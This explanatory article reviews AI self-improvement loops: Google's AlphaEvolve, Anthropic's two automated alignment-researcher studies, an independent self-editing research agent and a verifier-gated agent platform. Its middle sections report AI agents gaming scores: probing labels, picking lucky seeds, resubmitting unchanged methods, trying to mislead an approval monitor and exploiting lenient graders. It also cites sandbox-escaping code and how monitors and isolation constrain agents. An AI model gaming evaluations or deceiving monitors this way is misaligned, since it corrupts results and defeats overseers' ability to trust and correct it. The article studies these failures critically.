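Google began selling AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026, with a similar division of labour. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) explains that customers run the evaluator on their own systems and send back only the scores. In the same article, a director at the software company JetBrains says that engineers still own "the benchmark, review, and release decision".

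### What Google reported in 2026

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the first year after the announcement, says that the system has moved from pilot tests to a core part of Google's infrastructure. Engineers regularly use it to design TPUs. It improved the rules that Spanner, a Google database, uses to reorganise stored data, which reduced the data written per request by 20%. It also helped find compiler changes that reduced the storage software takes up by nearly 9%. These are again the company's own figures.

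The review contains no new figure for the scheduling rule or for Gemini's training time, so the public evidence that the 0.7% gain lasted ends in May 2025, when the rule had been running for over a year. The gain may well have continued, but a rule tuned to one mix of jobs and machines could lose its advantage as the mix changes, and a tiling rule could become outdated with a new generation of chips. Google has little reason to publish failures, so nobody outside the company knows how many other programs did well in testing and then performed poorly in production.

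Later in 2026, Google made much broader claims about self-improvement. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* relays a *Financial Times* interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of DeepMind, partly credited recursive self-improvement for Gemini 4's progress. He did not explain how Google applied it. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini* (2026) reports that AI agents now control part of the computing power set aside for Gemini and use it to run experiments, including building and training test models, though a person still gives the final approval. Neither account includes a measurement comparable to the 23% or the 1%, so readers cannot tell how much the feedback has grown since 2025.

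### Why the result carried over

The simulator tested the scheduling rule under conditions close to production. It used records from the same data centres that would run the rule, and the test data came from a recent period. The kernel test was even closer to production because it timed the code on the type of hardware that would run it, with matrix shapes from real users. The gap between prototype and production was much wider for Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, whose method did not carry over from small models to a production model.

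The changes were also narrow, which limited the damage an inaccurate test could cause. If the simulator had modelled job arrivals incorrectly, the new rule might have stranded more resources than the old one, but every job would still have gone to a machine that could run it. A poor tiling rule would have slowed training, but the multiplication would still have been correct.

Google could then directly measure the outcomes it cared about, training time and stranded resources across the fleet. If the scheduling rule had performed worse than expected, engineers could have restored the old function, and the rule's effects would have faded as the jobs it had placed ended.

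## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers: two attempts to move from small models to large ones

Automated alignment researchers are AI agents that search for better ways to make other AI models behave as their designers intend. Anthropic published two studies of these agents, in April and August 2026. In both, Claude agents wrote a training method, tried it on a small open model and used the resulting score to plan the next attempt.

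These prototypes were further from production than AlphaEvolve's simulator. The agents mostly worked on models with a few billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A method that helps a model of that size may not help a much larger one. In April, a promising method produced no clear gain on a production model. The methods from August still worked on larger models, but the increase in size was probably much smaller than in April.

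### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave their agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model, the teacher, labels a set of training examples and gets some wrong. A stronger model, the student, then learns from these labels. Ideally, the student performs as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Researchers study the problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and the weak teacher stands in for those people.

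In the main task, the models judged which of two chat replies was better. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Wen and colleagues measured success as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

Suppose the teacher picks the better reply 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% if it learned from correct labels. If the student reaches 70% with the teacher's labels, it has recovered 10 of the 20 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a negative PGR means it is worse.

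### What the agents achieved in five days

The study used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in its own sandbox, where it could write code, train models and analyse the results. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and saved their code where the others could use it. Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels from the sandboxes and put the scoring on a remote server. An agent sent its predictions to the server and received a PGR.

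Each agent also began with a different, deliberately vague research direction. According to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's post summarising the study, agents without separate directions soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Prescribing a fixed workflow also hurt, because the agents did better when they could run a small experiment before committing to a full one.

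Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five further days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. In the example above, these scores would correspond to accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%.

The comparison favours the agents in some ways. The human researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and put in far more hours. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so their score was not strictly a held-out result. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set was "essentially" a validation set.

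Some agents took advantage of this. In an extreme case, an agent trained many versions that differed only in their random starting conditions, kept the luckiest and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out some correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Limiting submissions stopped such behaviour only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

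Agents found other shortcuts in mathematics and coding. The mathematics task was to judge whether an answer was correct, and one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. In the coding task, an agent could run a program to see whether it worked. Both shortcuts produced correct labels without the teacher's help, which defeated the purpose. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these hacks, and Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected them.

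They therefore ran the main search only on chat replies, where hacking was harder, and kept mathematics and coding for testing the finished methods.

### From chat to mathematics, coding and Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers applied two of the agents' leading methods to the new subjects. They could adjust each method's settings but not add or remove parts. They then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using Anthropic's training infrastructure.

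| Test | How it differed from the search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | New subject | PGR of 0.94 for the best method and 0.75 for the runner-up |
| Coding | New subject, in which the untrained student was weaker | PGR of 0.47 for the best method; the runner-up made matters worse |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | New model, data and training infrastructure | A gain of 0.5 points, which is within the noise |

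The results weakened as conditions differed more from those of the search. Even so, the PGR of 0.47 on coding was double that of the best method the researchers had tuned by hand. The runner-up failed on coding because it relied heavily on the student's own judgements before training, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

The result in the Sonnet 4 row probably comes from a different method than the best one, which scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues, who give the technical details, call the method tried on Sonnet 4 "one of" the top ideas and identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on chat replies. Anthropic, however, says that it tried the agents' "most effective method" on Sonnet 4, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reported that the winning method had failed in production.

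The method they did try corrects the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. It prompts the untrained student to choose the better of two replies, using several wordings and both orders, and records how strongly the student prefers one. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine this preference with an estimate of how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, and trains the student on the corrected labels. Finally, it repeats the correction with the trained student's judgements.

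For example, suppose that the teacher is right 70% of the time and prefers reply A, while the untrained student gives A only a 20% chance of being better. The combined probability that A is better is

0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37,

so the corrected label favours B. If the student were undecided, at 50%, the result would be 0.7 and the label would still favour A. The method can therefore overrule the teacher only when the student has a clear preference of its own.

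On Anthropic's production data, the untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not draw out the model's knowledge, because they asked it only for a single-token answer, A or B, and did not let it reason first. In its post, Anthropic also describes the scoring method as quite simple and adds that the trial covered only one idea.

Anthropic also offers the more general explanation that the agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and data they are given. The runner-up's failure on coding supports this. The trial on Sonnet 4 is also consistent with it, but the model, the data and the infrastructure all changed in that single trial, so it cannot show which change was responsible.

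Testing on a small prototype can also rule out ideas that would work at full scale. Wen and colleagues found that approaches based on reinforcement learning, or on examples placed in the prompt, mostly failed because the small models lacked the ability to use them. These approaches might have worked on a larger model, but a loop that keeps only what works on the small one would discard them without testing that.

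### Ten failures and a stricter test

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied the same basic loop to a different task. Their agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, which the researchers call alignment failures. These include deception, in which a model under pressure states something it knows to be false, and sycophancy, in which it gives in to a user's mistaken belief. For each failure, the researchers chose an open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters with plenty of room to improve.

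Five agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each cycle, an agent read a survey of published methods and the results so far, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for the other agents.

The design addressed several weaknesses of the April study:

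| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Score that the agents tried to raise | PGR on one chat task | Combined score on three to five benchmarks |
| What an agent submitted | Predictions for the test questions | A trained model |
| Tests withheld from the agents | Mathematics and coding, used after the search | One further benchmark for each failure, and an automated audit |
| Limit on capability loss | None described | Three tests of general ability |
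| Review before a method ran | None described | An agent read the code |

The score for each benchmark is the fraction by which the new method closes the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. If the untrained model scores 0.6 and the trained one 0.8, the method has closed half the gap. The PGR is similar, but its upper limit is what the model could achieve with correct labels rather than a perfect score, so the percentages from the two studies are not comparable.

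The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which makes it hard to score well by improving on one benchmark at the expense of another. A method that closes 90%, 80% and 1% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 57%, but a geometric mean of only 19%. A method that doesn't improve results on one of the benchmarks gets an overall score of zero.

The agents knew which benchmarks they would be scored on but never saw the test questions. Because they submitted trained models, they could no longer discover the labels by changing one answer at a time. The withheld benchmark was stored under a separate user account, where the agents could not read it. It tested the same kind of failure with different material, although for some failures it was only another part of a benchmark the agents were already optimising for.

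Before any method ran, a monitor that was also a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or trained the small model on text from Claude or any larger model. Another monitor rejected a method if its code did not match the description in the paper. If an agent edited its code after approval, it had to seek approval again.

### How much ability the models lost

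Training a model to behave better can make it less useful. The study therefore tested general knowledge, grade-school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions, and rejected any method that caused a statistically clear decline. In its summary of the August study, Anthropic says the agents found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities".

The technical report supports a weaker claim. The ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The method for reducing reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. These losses passed because each test had only 200 or 300 questions, too few to reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the limit rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

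Lower scores on all ten tests of the same ability are unlikely to be chance, even if no single drop is conclusive. Someone preparing to use these methods in a product would want larger tests and would have to decide how much loss of ability to accept for the better behaviour.

### Results on small and larger models

The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the benchmarks they were optimising. The researchers then ran a leading method for each failure on a larger model, sometimes from a different family.

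| Failure | Gap closed on the small model | Small model | Larger model | Increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Qwen, 2B | Qwen, 4B | 2× |
| Deception | 82% | Gemma, 2B | Gemma, 9B | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | 79% | Qwen, 2B | Qwen, 4B | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | Phi, 3.8B | Olmo, 7B | 1.8× |
| Social bias | 60% | Olmo, 7B | Phi, 14B | 2× |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Phi, 3.8B | Phi, 14B | 3.7× |
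| Power seeking | 41% | Llama, 3B | Phi, 14B | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | 40% | Llama, 3B | Llama, 8B | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Olmo, 7B | Phi, 14B | 2× |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Qwen, 2B | Qwen, 4B | 2× |

(B stands for billion parameters. Prompt injection means that a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, and a jailbreak is a disguised harmful request that it agrees to.)

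The percentages are somewhat too high, because each is the best of between 44 and 221 attempts. On the withheld benchmarks, which are better evidence, the highest-scoring method for each failure improved on the untrained model in all ten cases, and the gains persisted on the larger models. However, six of the ten larger models were at most about twice the size of the small one, and none exceeded 14 billion parameters.

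The researchers also used Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One model invents a situation that might provoke the bad behaviour and converses with the model under test. A judge then rates the worst moment of the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The agents could not optimise for these audits, and nobody used the audits to choose methods. Models trained with the new methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length, which is the strongest evidence in the study that the methods changed behaviour in general.

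The audits also showed that a higher benchmark score did not always mean better behaviour. For deception, the winning method lowered the audit score from 7.5 to 5.7, but a mid-ranked method lowered it to 5.4. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, compared with 2.1 for the winning method and 2.5 for a mid-ranked one. The mid-ranked methods already gave most of the benefit, although the researchers compared only four methods for each failure.

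### The comparison with 28 researchers

The study also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven.

The human researchers could not test their ideas. They described a method in writing, and the study team had it implemented and scored. The agents saw the result of every attempt, made roughly 150 attempts at each failure and were judged on their best. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea, so much of their advantage probably came from being able to try again. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not regard this as a direct comparison, but they take it as a reason to let agents search for promising methods and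 have people refine them.

The size of the agents' advantage over the human ideas also depends on which scores one compares. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six human ideas closed an average of 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea.

In a more even comparison, 30 teams of agents started from a human idea and another 30 chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that the agents did not need an expert's starting point, at least for problems that already have benchmarks and a large literature. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of the agents' methods were variations on one published technique.

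### Searching directly on larger models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also let agents search on larger models from the start. Twelve agents spent a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve spent a week on one with 72 billion. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, with the Petri audit as their score, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

These searches had an extra limit on how often a model could refuse harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything looks very safe. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted method scored 21.6, while one that refused too much scored 48.0. Of the 73 methods the study rejected for this model, 69 had exceeded the limit. Without the limit, the loop would have selected a less helpful model, and the reported improvement would have been more than twice as large.

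The last trial came closest to production. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some initial alignment-related training, but not most of the training Anthropic normally gives a model before release. To keep the trial fast and cheap, Anthropic let Sonnet 5 create training data but not change the training method.

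It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

However, the measure favours the new solution. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the same audit score used to compare the two models, and 65% was the best of many attempts. Normal training presumably had to address many problems beyond the ten in the audit. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say that the finding does not directly apply to alignment as a whole, and they did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. These limits qualify Anthropic's statement that the solution was "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than its production procedure.

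The agents in this trial developed the solution on Opus 4.8 itself, so the trial does not show that a method can move from a small model to a production model. A developer who uses this approach still has to find out whether a better audit score means better behaviour in real use, and has to let the loop run on a much more capable model.

### What the monitors caught

After each run in the main August study, another monitor read the full record of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 records, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents had made training data that imitated a benchmark or had tried to mislead the monitor that approved their code. Only one of the 39 attempts ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and the study reported none of them as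 a winning method.

The 2.4% counts only detected cheating, so the true rate may be higher. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. The monitor would be less useful with a model that concealed its intentions. The April study gives no comparable rate, so there is no way to tell whether the new design reduced cheating.

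The agents could search the web throughout, which may have been more access than they needed. In a separate experiment on sycophancy, agents with a stored literature survey but no internet access did no worse than agents with both. Each version ran only once, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that restricting the agents' access might not have hurt their performance much.

### Why the August methods may have carried over better

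Of the possible explanations, the use of several benchmarks has the most direct support. In one experiment, agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on another, and it worsened results on a third. It did close 69.4% of the gap on the withheld benchmark, so optimising on one benchmark can still produce a method that works on another.

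In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each optimised a different benchmark, and all of them improved on it. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried each team's best method on three benchmarks it had not seen, the average change was close to zero. Optimising several benchmarks at once therefore seems to help a method work on new tests. But these experiments did not include larger models, so they do not show that it also helps a method work at a different scale. And the best method from April had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics even though its search used only chat replies.

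The two attempts also differed in how much larger the second model was than the first. Anthropic does not publish the size of Sonnet 4, but it is almost certainly far more than 4.7 times the size of a model with 4 billion parameters. The April trial also changed the data and the training infrastructure. The same label-correction method might have worked on a model with 14 billion parameters, and the August methods might have failed on Sonnet 4.

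How the researchers chose methods for the larger models may also have mattered. In August, they picked whichever leading method did best on the withheld benchmark, which favours methods that work beyond the conditions of the search. The August methods were also much more conventional than several of the April ones, and a technique that has already worked for other researchers on other models is more likely to work again.

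The April conclusion is also based on one method and one trial, while the August study tested ten methods on larger models. The August agents were a newer version of Claude and worked on a different problem. Because all of these things changed together, the two studies do not isolate a cause. Anthropic could learn more by moving the August methods unchanged from the small open models to an early version of Claude. It could also repeat the April search, scoring methods on several subjects, and then test the highest-scoring method on a production model alongside the method that scored 0.97.

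## The Infinity Machine: a research agent built around a part it cannot edit

The Infinity Machine is a research agent that can propose changes to its own instructions and tools, but not to the part that grades it. Ganesan, an independent researcher, designed it for one person with a laptop and a cloud account. Unlike Anthropic's agents, which searched for ways to improve other models, the Infinity Machine is meant to improve both its own answers to research problems and the way it looks for them. So far it has improved only its answers.

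The Infinity Machine works on problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding a shorter quantum circuit or a chip design that uses less energy. Its proposer, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, receives the problem, notes on earlier attempts and one earlier solution. It has up to about an hour to write and run its own search programs, then submits a solution and a lab notebook. The machine makes at most about fifteen of these long attempts per problem, whereas a system like AlphaEvolve relies on many quick edits.

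### What the agent can and cannot edit

Ganesan calls the editable part the genome. It contains the agent's prompts, tools and skills, and a playbook of lessons, each with citations to the runs that support it. It also contains the procedure that a second agent, the meta agent, follows when proposing changes to the genome.

The fixed part is the kernel. It runs the agents, records what they do, grades their solutions, controls spending, stores the hidden test data and every version of the genome, and contains the gate for self-changes. Anything that would let the agent change its own grade belongs in the kernel. The language models' weights never change.

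In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, Weng (2026) recommends a similar division. She is concerned that a program able to edit the system it runs on can break the boundaries that system relies on. She would probably keep the evaluator and permission controls outside the loop, and add held-out tests, audits of the agents' records and human review of important decisions.

The agent cannot edit the kernel, but Ganesan repaired several bugs in it during the study and three times wrote new search strategies for it to assign to proposers.

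### One proposed change, from notes to rejection

Only one change that the system wrote for itself reached the gate. After 16 runs on three problems, the system reviewed the agents' notes and wrote four lessons for the playbook. One was to list the approaches that earlier runs had tried and pick a new one. Another was that a faster search on a stand-in score is not progress unless that score tracks the real one. The other two were to run a one-minute trial before a long search and to use the checking tool supplied with the task.

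The gate first checks the files. A change may touch at most 12 files, all in the genome, and every kernel file must stay byte-for-byte identical. The gate then compares the current and changed versions on five small programming tasks, three of which Ganesan calls held-in and two held-out.

| | Current version | With the four lessons | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-in score | 0.927 | 0.944 | A fall of 0.03 |
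| Held-out score | 1.000 | 1.000 | A fall of 0.03 |
| Cost | $2.72 | $5.50 | 1.5 times the current cost |

The gate rejected the lessons because they made the agent run more experiments, which doubled its cost. If the cost had stayed within the limit, the changed genome would have become the active version. The whole test took 57 minutes and cost $8.22.

It is hard to say whether the lessons should have been rejected. A gain of 0.017 from one run per task could easily be noise. The current version already had a perfect held-out score, so those tasks could show a decline but not an improvement. Merging intervals or packing bins is also a poor test of advice about open research problems. The gate uses the held-out tasks to decide which changes to accept, so they are not a held-out test in the sense used here.

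The gate never tested a proposal from the meta agent, so every result below came from the original genome. Ganesan acknowledges that there is no evidence yet of self-improvement on these problems.

One rejected change is little evidence of whether the design can work. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes AIDE², the system where Ganesan got the idea of hidden scores. AIDE² also had a fixed rule for accepting rewrites, and it accepted 7 of 99 in eight days. The average hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, and the final agent also beat the original on four benchmarks not used in the selection.

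### What each constraint prevents

| Constraint | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| A fresh container for every run, with the network off by default | Leftovers from one run affect the next, or an agent reaches systems outside the experiment |
| Hidden test data that no agent can read | An agent fits its solution to the test |
| Grading in a separate container | An agent alters the grader or reports a success it did not achieve |
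| Rejection of edits to the kernel | A self-change raises the score by weakening the gate |
| Spending caps for each run and session | One run consumes the budget |
| Human review of gains above 0.3 | A faulty score puts a bad change into use |
| Stored versions of the genome | A harmful change remains after someone has noticed it |

Some of these came from experience. One run cost $7.15 and pushed a session with a $10 budget to $13.88, so Ganesan added a cap for each run, normally $4. The kernel checks the cap before each model call, so a run can still go slightly over.

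Only some of the problems have hidden data. For the others, an exact program checks whether an answer is valid, and the kernel produces the "private" score by running the same program again. This protects against tampering but not against a mistake in the program.

The kernel holds any self-change that raises the score by more than 0.3 until a person has reviewed it, because a sudden jump may mean the test is broken. This rule could never have been triggered on the five tasks in the gate. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the current version already had 0.927 and 1.000, so a change could gain at most 0.073. A threshold based on the remaining room for improvement would make more sense, such as requiring review when a change closes half of the gap to a perfect score.

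Even a well-chosen threshold would miss small false gains. On one research problem, an invalid answer scored 0.813, while the best valid one scored 0.800. The review rule also covers only changes to the genome, so it didn't apply to that answer.

Rollback is also untested in practice. No self-change became active, so there was nothing to undo.

### Results on research problems

Ganesan first ran the system on fourteen problems and later added a chip design. These are six of the fifteen:

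| Problem | Before | After | Test on unseen data | Runs | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates added to fit 26 quantum circuits to a processor | 68,559 (SABRE, a standard method) | 12,087 | None | 13 | $21 |
| Energy per operation in a chip design | 578.9 fJ | 128.8 fJ | 130.1 fJ on a hidden workload | 9 | $11 |
| Score for travelling-salesman routes | 0.58 | 0.88 | Both scores are for hidden maps | 4 | $8 |
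| Error of a small language model, in bits per byte | 1.338 | 1.272 (target 1.066) | None reported | 12 | $9, plus about $25 or more for a GPU |
| Preparing a quantum error-correcting code | 44 gates in 8 layers | 44 gates in 6 layers | None | 9 | $20 |
| New planets in telescope data | None | 1 unconfirmed candidate | Predicted dips in starlight appeared in two later periods | 14 | $58 |

(fJ stands for femtojoules. The runs are completed attempts by proposers.)

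The first fourteen problems and the test of the four lessons cost about $180 in model use, excluding rented computing. The system did not improve on the published record for four of the problems. Across the fourteen, 39 of 104 recorded runs beat the solution they started from, but in eight of those 39, some or all of the gain was due to a grader that Ganesan later corrected.

Some of the comparisons overstate the system's advantage. Its circuit-fitting programs ran for minutes to an hour per circuit, while the standard tools mostly needed seconds to minutes. pytket, another existing tool, added 35,685 gates on the same circuits, which makes it a harder baseline to beat than SABRE. The chip energies come from simulation. Ganesan did not repeat any search to see how much the results vary.

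Ganesan also did much of the work, choosing the problems, writing the graders and starting solutions, and updating the notes between sessions. On one mathematics problem, six runs found nothing. Ganesan then replaced the search strategies by hand, and the next session beat the record. Without a matched comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the credit belongs to Ganesan and how much to the agent.

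### A protected grader can still be wrong

Proposers gamed lenient graders four times, usually within one round. Ganesan reports that two graders the operator wrote were exploitable for a full round before they were fixed. The graders accepted the agents' answers as written, so the agents did not need to break into the kernel.

Hidden data did not solve this problem. In the search for planets, Ganesan corrected the grader and rescored one set of claims. The public score fell from 94.5 to 30.5, and the hidden-data score fell from 77.5 to 21.75. The hidden-data score had been inflated by about as much as the public one because both relied on the same faulty rules.

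Isolation stops an agent from changing the grader but doesn't make the grader correct. It can even preserve a mistake, since someone outside the loop has to notice it. In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), doctoral student Alex Iacob says that a self-improving agent "can only get as good as the test that scores it". Iacob's team lets the evaluator evolve with the agent so that the test keeps getting harder. That may help when the test has become too easy for the agent, but it removes the fixed standard that makes rounds comparable.

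AIDE² gives a milder example of a faulty grader. On one task, the hidden scoring script crashed on every test case if a single case failed, so it could reject mostly sound work. The evolved agent added a patch that prevented this. The patch helped, but an agent that can affect how its evaluation runs could also make a change that only inflates its score.

Hidden scores can still discourage gaming. AIDE² tested its agents on 38 cases of writing faster GPU code and checked whether the measured speed-up also appeared in real training. The original agent gamed the measurement in 55% of cases and the final one in 32%.

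Ganesan found that the best defence combined hidden data with tests of the grader itself. These tests used known correct answers, deliberately false ones and an independent reviewer. The final planet grader accepted 47 of 60 known planet candidates from one catalogue and rejected all 80 random false claims, but random claims are easier to reject than claims from an agent looking for a weakness. Reading the agents' reports also helped, because in two of the four incidents the agents had openly described what they were doing.

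### Replacing human approval

If an agent writes a grader, the kernel normally keeps the grader inactive until a person approves it. In autonomous mode, an agent chooses the problem and writes the grader, and three automatic checks replace human approval.

The kernel first runs the grader on at least four answers whose correct results are known, including some that the grader must reject. Another agent then checks that the problem is still open and tries to construct invalid answers that the grader will accept. The kernel itself runs the grader on each of these answers, and if the grader accepts even one, it fails the audit. If the grader passes, the search begins. Afterwards, a third agent that has never seen the grader writes its own program to check the best answer. This check can expose a false result, but it comes too late to prevent a search with a bad grader.

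Ganesan ran this mode three times, for $7.59 to $9.97 per run. The first run's task was to find the largest set of 16-bit words that remain distinguishable after any two bits are lost. The first agent gave the record as 215 words, but the auditor found a public set of 223 and rejected the task. Without the audit, the system might have reported a known result as a discovery. After the correction, the search tied the record, as did the searches in the other two runs.

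In the second run, all three checks missed a serious error because they established which solutions were valid, but not whether better ones scored higher. The task was to sort 31 numbers with as few comparisons as possible, and the agent had entered the scoring range backwards. The record of 180 comparisons scored 0.455, while a better solution with 179 would have scored 0.364. The system would therefore have treated a new record as a worse result and left it out of the report.

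Ganesan had made the same mistake on the chip design, but cancelled that session before any proposer started. A person can ask whether a score makes sense even when no rule requires it, while an automatic check covers only the errors its designer anticipated. Ganesan now plans to test the direction of the score, which would catch this error but not other unexpected ones.

In the third run, two literature databases blocked the agents for making too many requests, and the kernel approved the task based on a single web page. A person could also have waited for better information. Nobody has measured how often the three checks approve a faulty grader, and three runs are far too few to tell.

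### How much "we saw no attempt" supports

Ganesan writes, "We saw no attempt to read hidden splits or to escape a sandbox." He adds that he did not search the records systematically, so this is not a measured rate. An attempt could have failed without anyone noticing.

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) reports how often GPT-4 wrote code that would run outside the sandbox. Of 10,000 improvements it wrote to a program, 0.42% contained such code (95% confidence interval 0.31% to 0.57%). A warning in the code did not lower the rate. When the model gave a reason for removing the sandbox, the reason was usually efficiency.

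That rate doesn't apply to the Infinity Machine, because the older sandbox depended on a setting in the code that GPT-4 was rewriting, and Ganesan's agents have no such setting to change. They are also far more capable and work for much longer. But a behaviour that rare could easily go unseen. At 0.42% per run, even a perfect search of all 131 recorded runs would more likely than not find no instance of it.

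Ganesan's observation is therefore weak evidence that such attempts were not common or obvious. It provides almost no evidence that the containers would hold against an agent that tried to escape, because nobody reports testing them against one. The autonomous mode also gives some agents network access to read catalogues and papers, and the paper describes no filter limiting them to reading.

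## An agent platform that measures when a change may go live without a human

Ganesan's autonomous mode replaces human approval with automatic checks, but nobody has measured how often those checks are wrong. Wang and Qi (2026) argue in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* that a loop should run without a human only after someone has measured how often its checks are wrong. They work at Uniphore, whose platform hosts AI agents that talk to customers, call tools and write to business systems. The platform repairs these agents using records of their work in production, so the loop changes agents that already serve real users.

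The platform collects the records and sorts the failures, such as a wrong sequence of tool calls or outdated knowledge. It then rewrites the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions), corrects a tool's definition, updates a skill or fine-tunes a small model on examples from the records. An automatic gate evaluates the result, and the platform either deploys it or stops.

Wang and Qi's running example is an airline agent that cancels bookings without asking the customer first. The platform adds "confirm before any cancellation" to the prompt, a language model approves the edit, and it goes live. In their view, whether this is acceptable depends on how far the platform can trust the gate and how easily it can undo a mistake.

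### How well the gate agrees with a trusted reference

The gate uses trajectories, which are full records of the agent's attempts at a task. A verifier, which may be a program or a language model, marks each trajectory as a pass or a fail, and the gate admits a change if the changed agent does better. Verifier strength is how closely these marks agree with those of a trusted reference on the same trajectories. Wang and Qi measure it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to two lists of yes-or-no answers. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relation and −1 for perfect disagreement.

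Wang and Qi's main example uses τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer played by another language model. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives its airline agent a policy to follow and a mock database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A program can check whether the agent left the database in the correct state and whether its messages contained the required information. Wang and Qi used these two checks as their reference. They tested a verifier, a language model that judged written statements about what the agent should have done.

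They ran the agent four times on each of 20 test tasks. The reference passed 38 of the 80 trajectories and failed 42, and the language model's verdicts compared as follows:

| | Reference: pass | Reference: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Language model: pass | 30 | 4 (false admissions) |
| Language model: fail | 8 (false rejections) | 38 |

If *a* is the number that both pass, *d* the number that both fail, *b* the false admissions and *c* the false rejections, the coefficient is

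(*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*d* + *b*)(*d* + *c*)).

Here that gives

(30 × 38 − 4 × 8) / √(34 × 38 × 42 × 46) = 1,108 / 1,580 = 0.70.

A gate that approved everything would have *a* = 38, *b* = 42 and no rejections, so *c* and *d* would both be zero. The coefficient would then be undefined, because the top and bottom of the fraction would both be zero. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, resolve this by replacing the zero counts with a tiny number and letting it approach zero, which takes the coefficient to 0. If 90% of the trajectories were good, the same gate would have an accuracy (the share of matching verdicts) of 90%, but its coefficient would still be 0.

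The figure of 0.70 is uncertain because mistakes repeat when the agent attempts the same task again. All four false admissions came from one task, and the eight false rejections came from two. When Wang and Qi allowed for this, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.36 to 1.00.

A single number also doesn't show which way a verifier errs. A second verifier, which checked whether the agent had made the expected tool calls, had a strength of 0.67. It passed 21% of the failing trajectories, compared with 10% for the language model, but wrongly rejected fewer good ones. Only false admissions let a worse change through, so Wang and Qi recommend a separate limit on them where they are especially harmful. Showing that the false-admission rate is no higher than 5% would take about 59 different tasks that the reference fails, with no false admissions among them. A verifier with a true rate of 5% would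 make no false admissions on 59 such tasks just under 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹).

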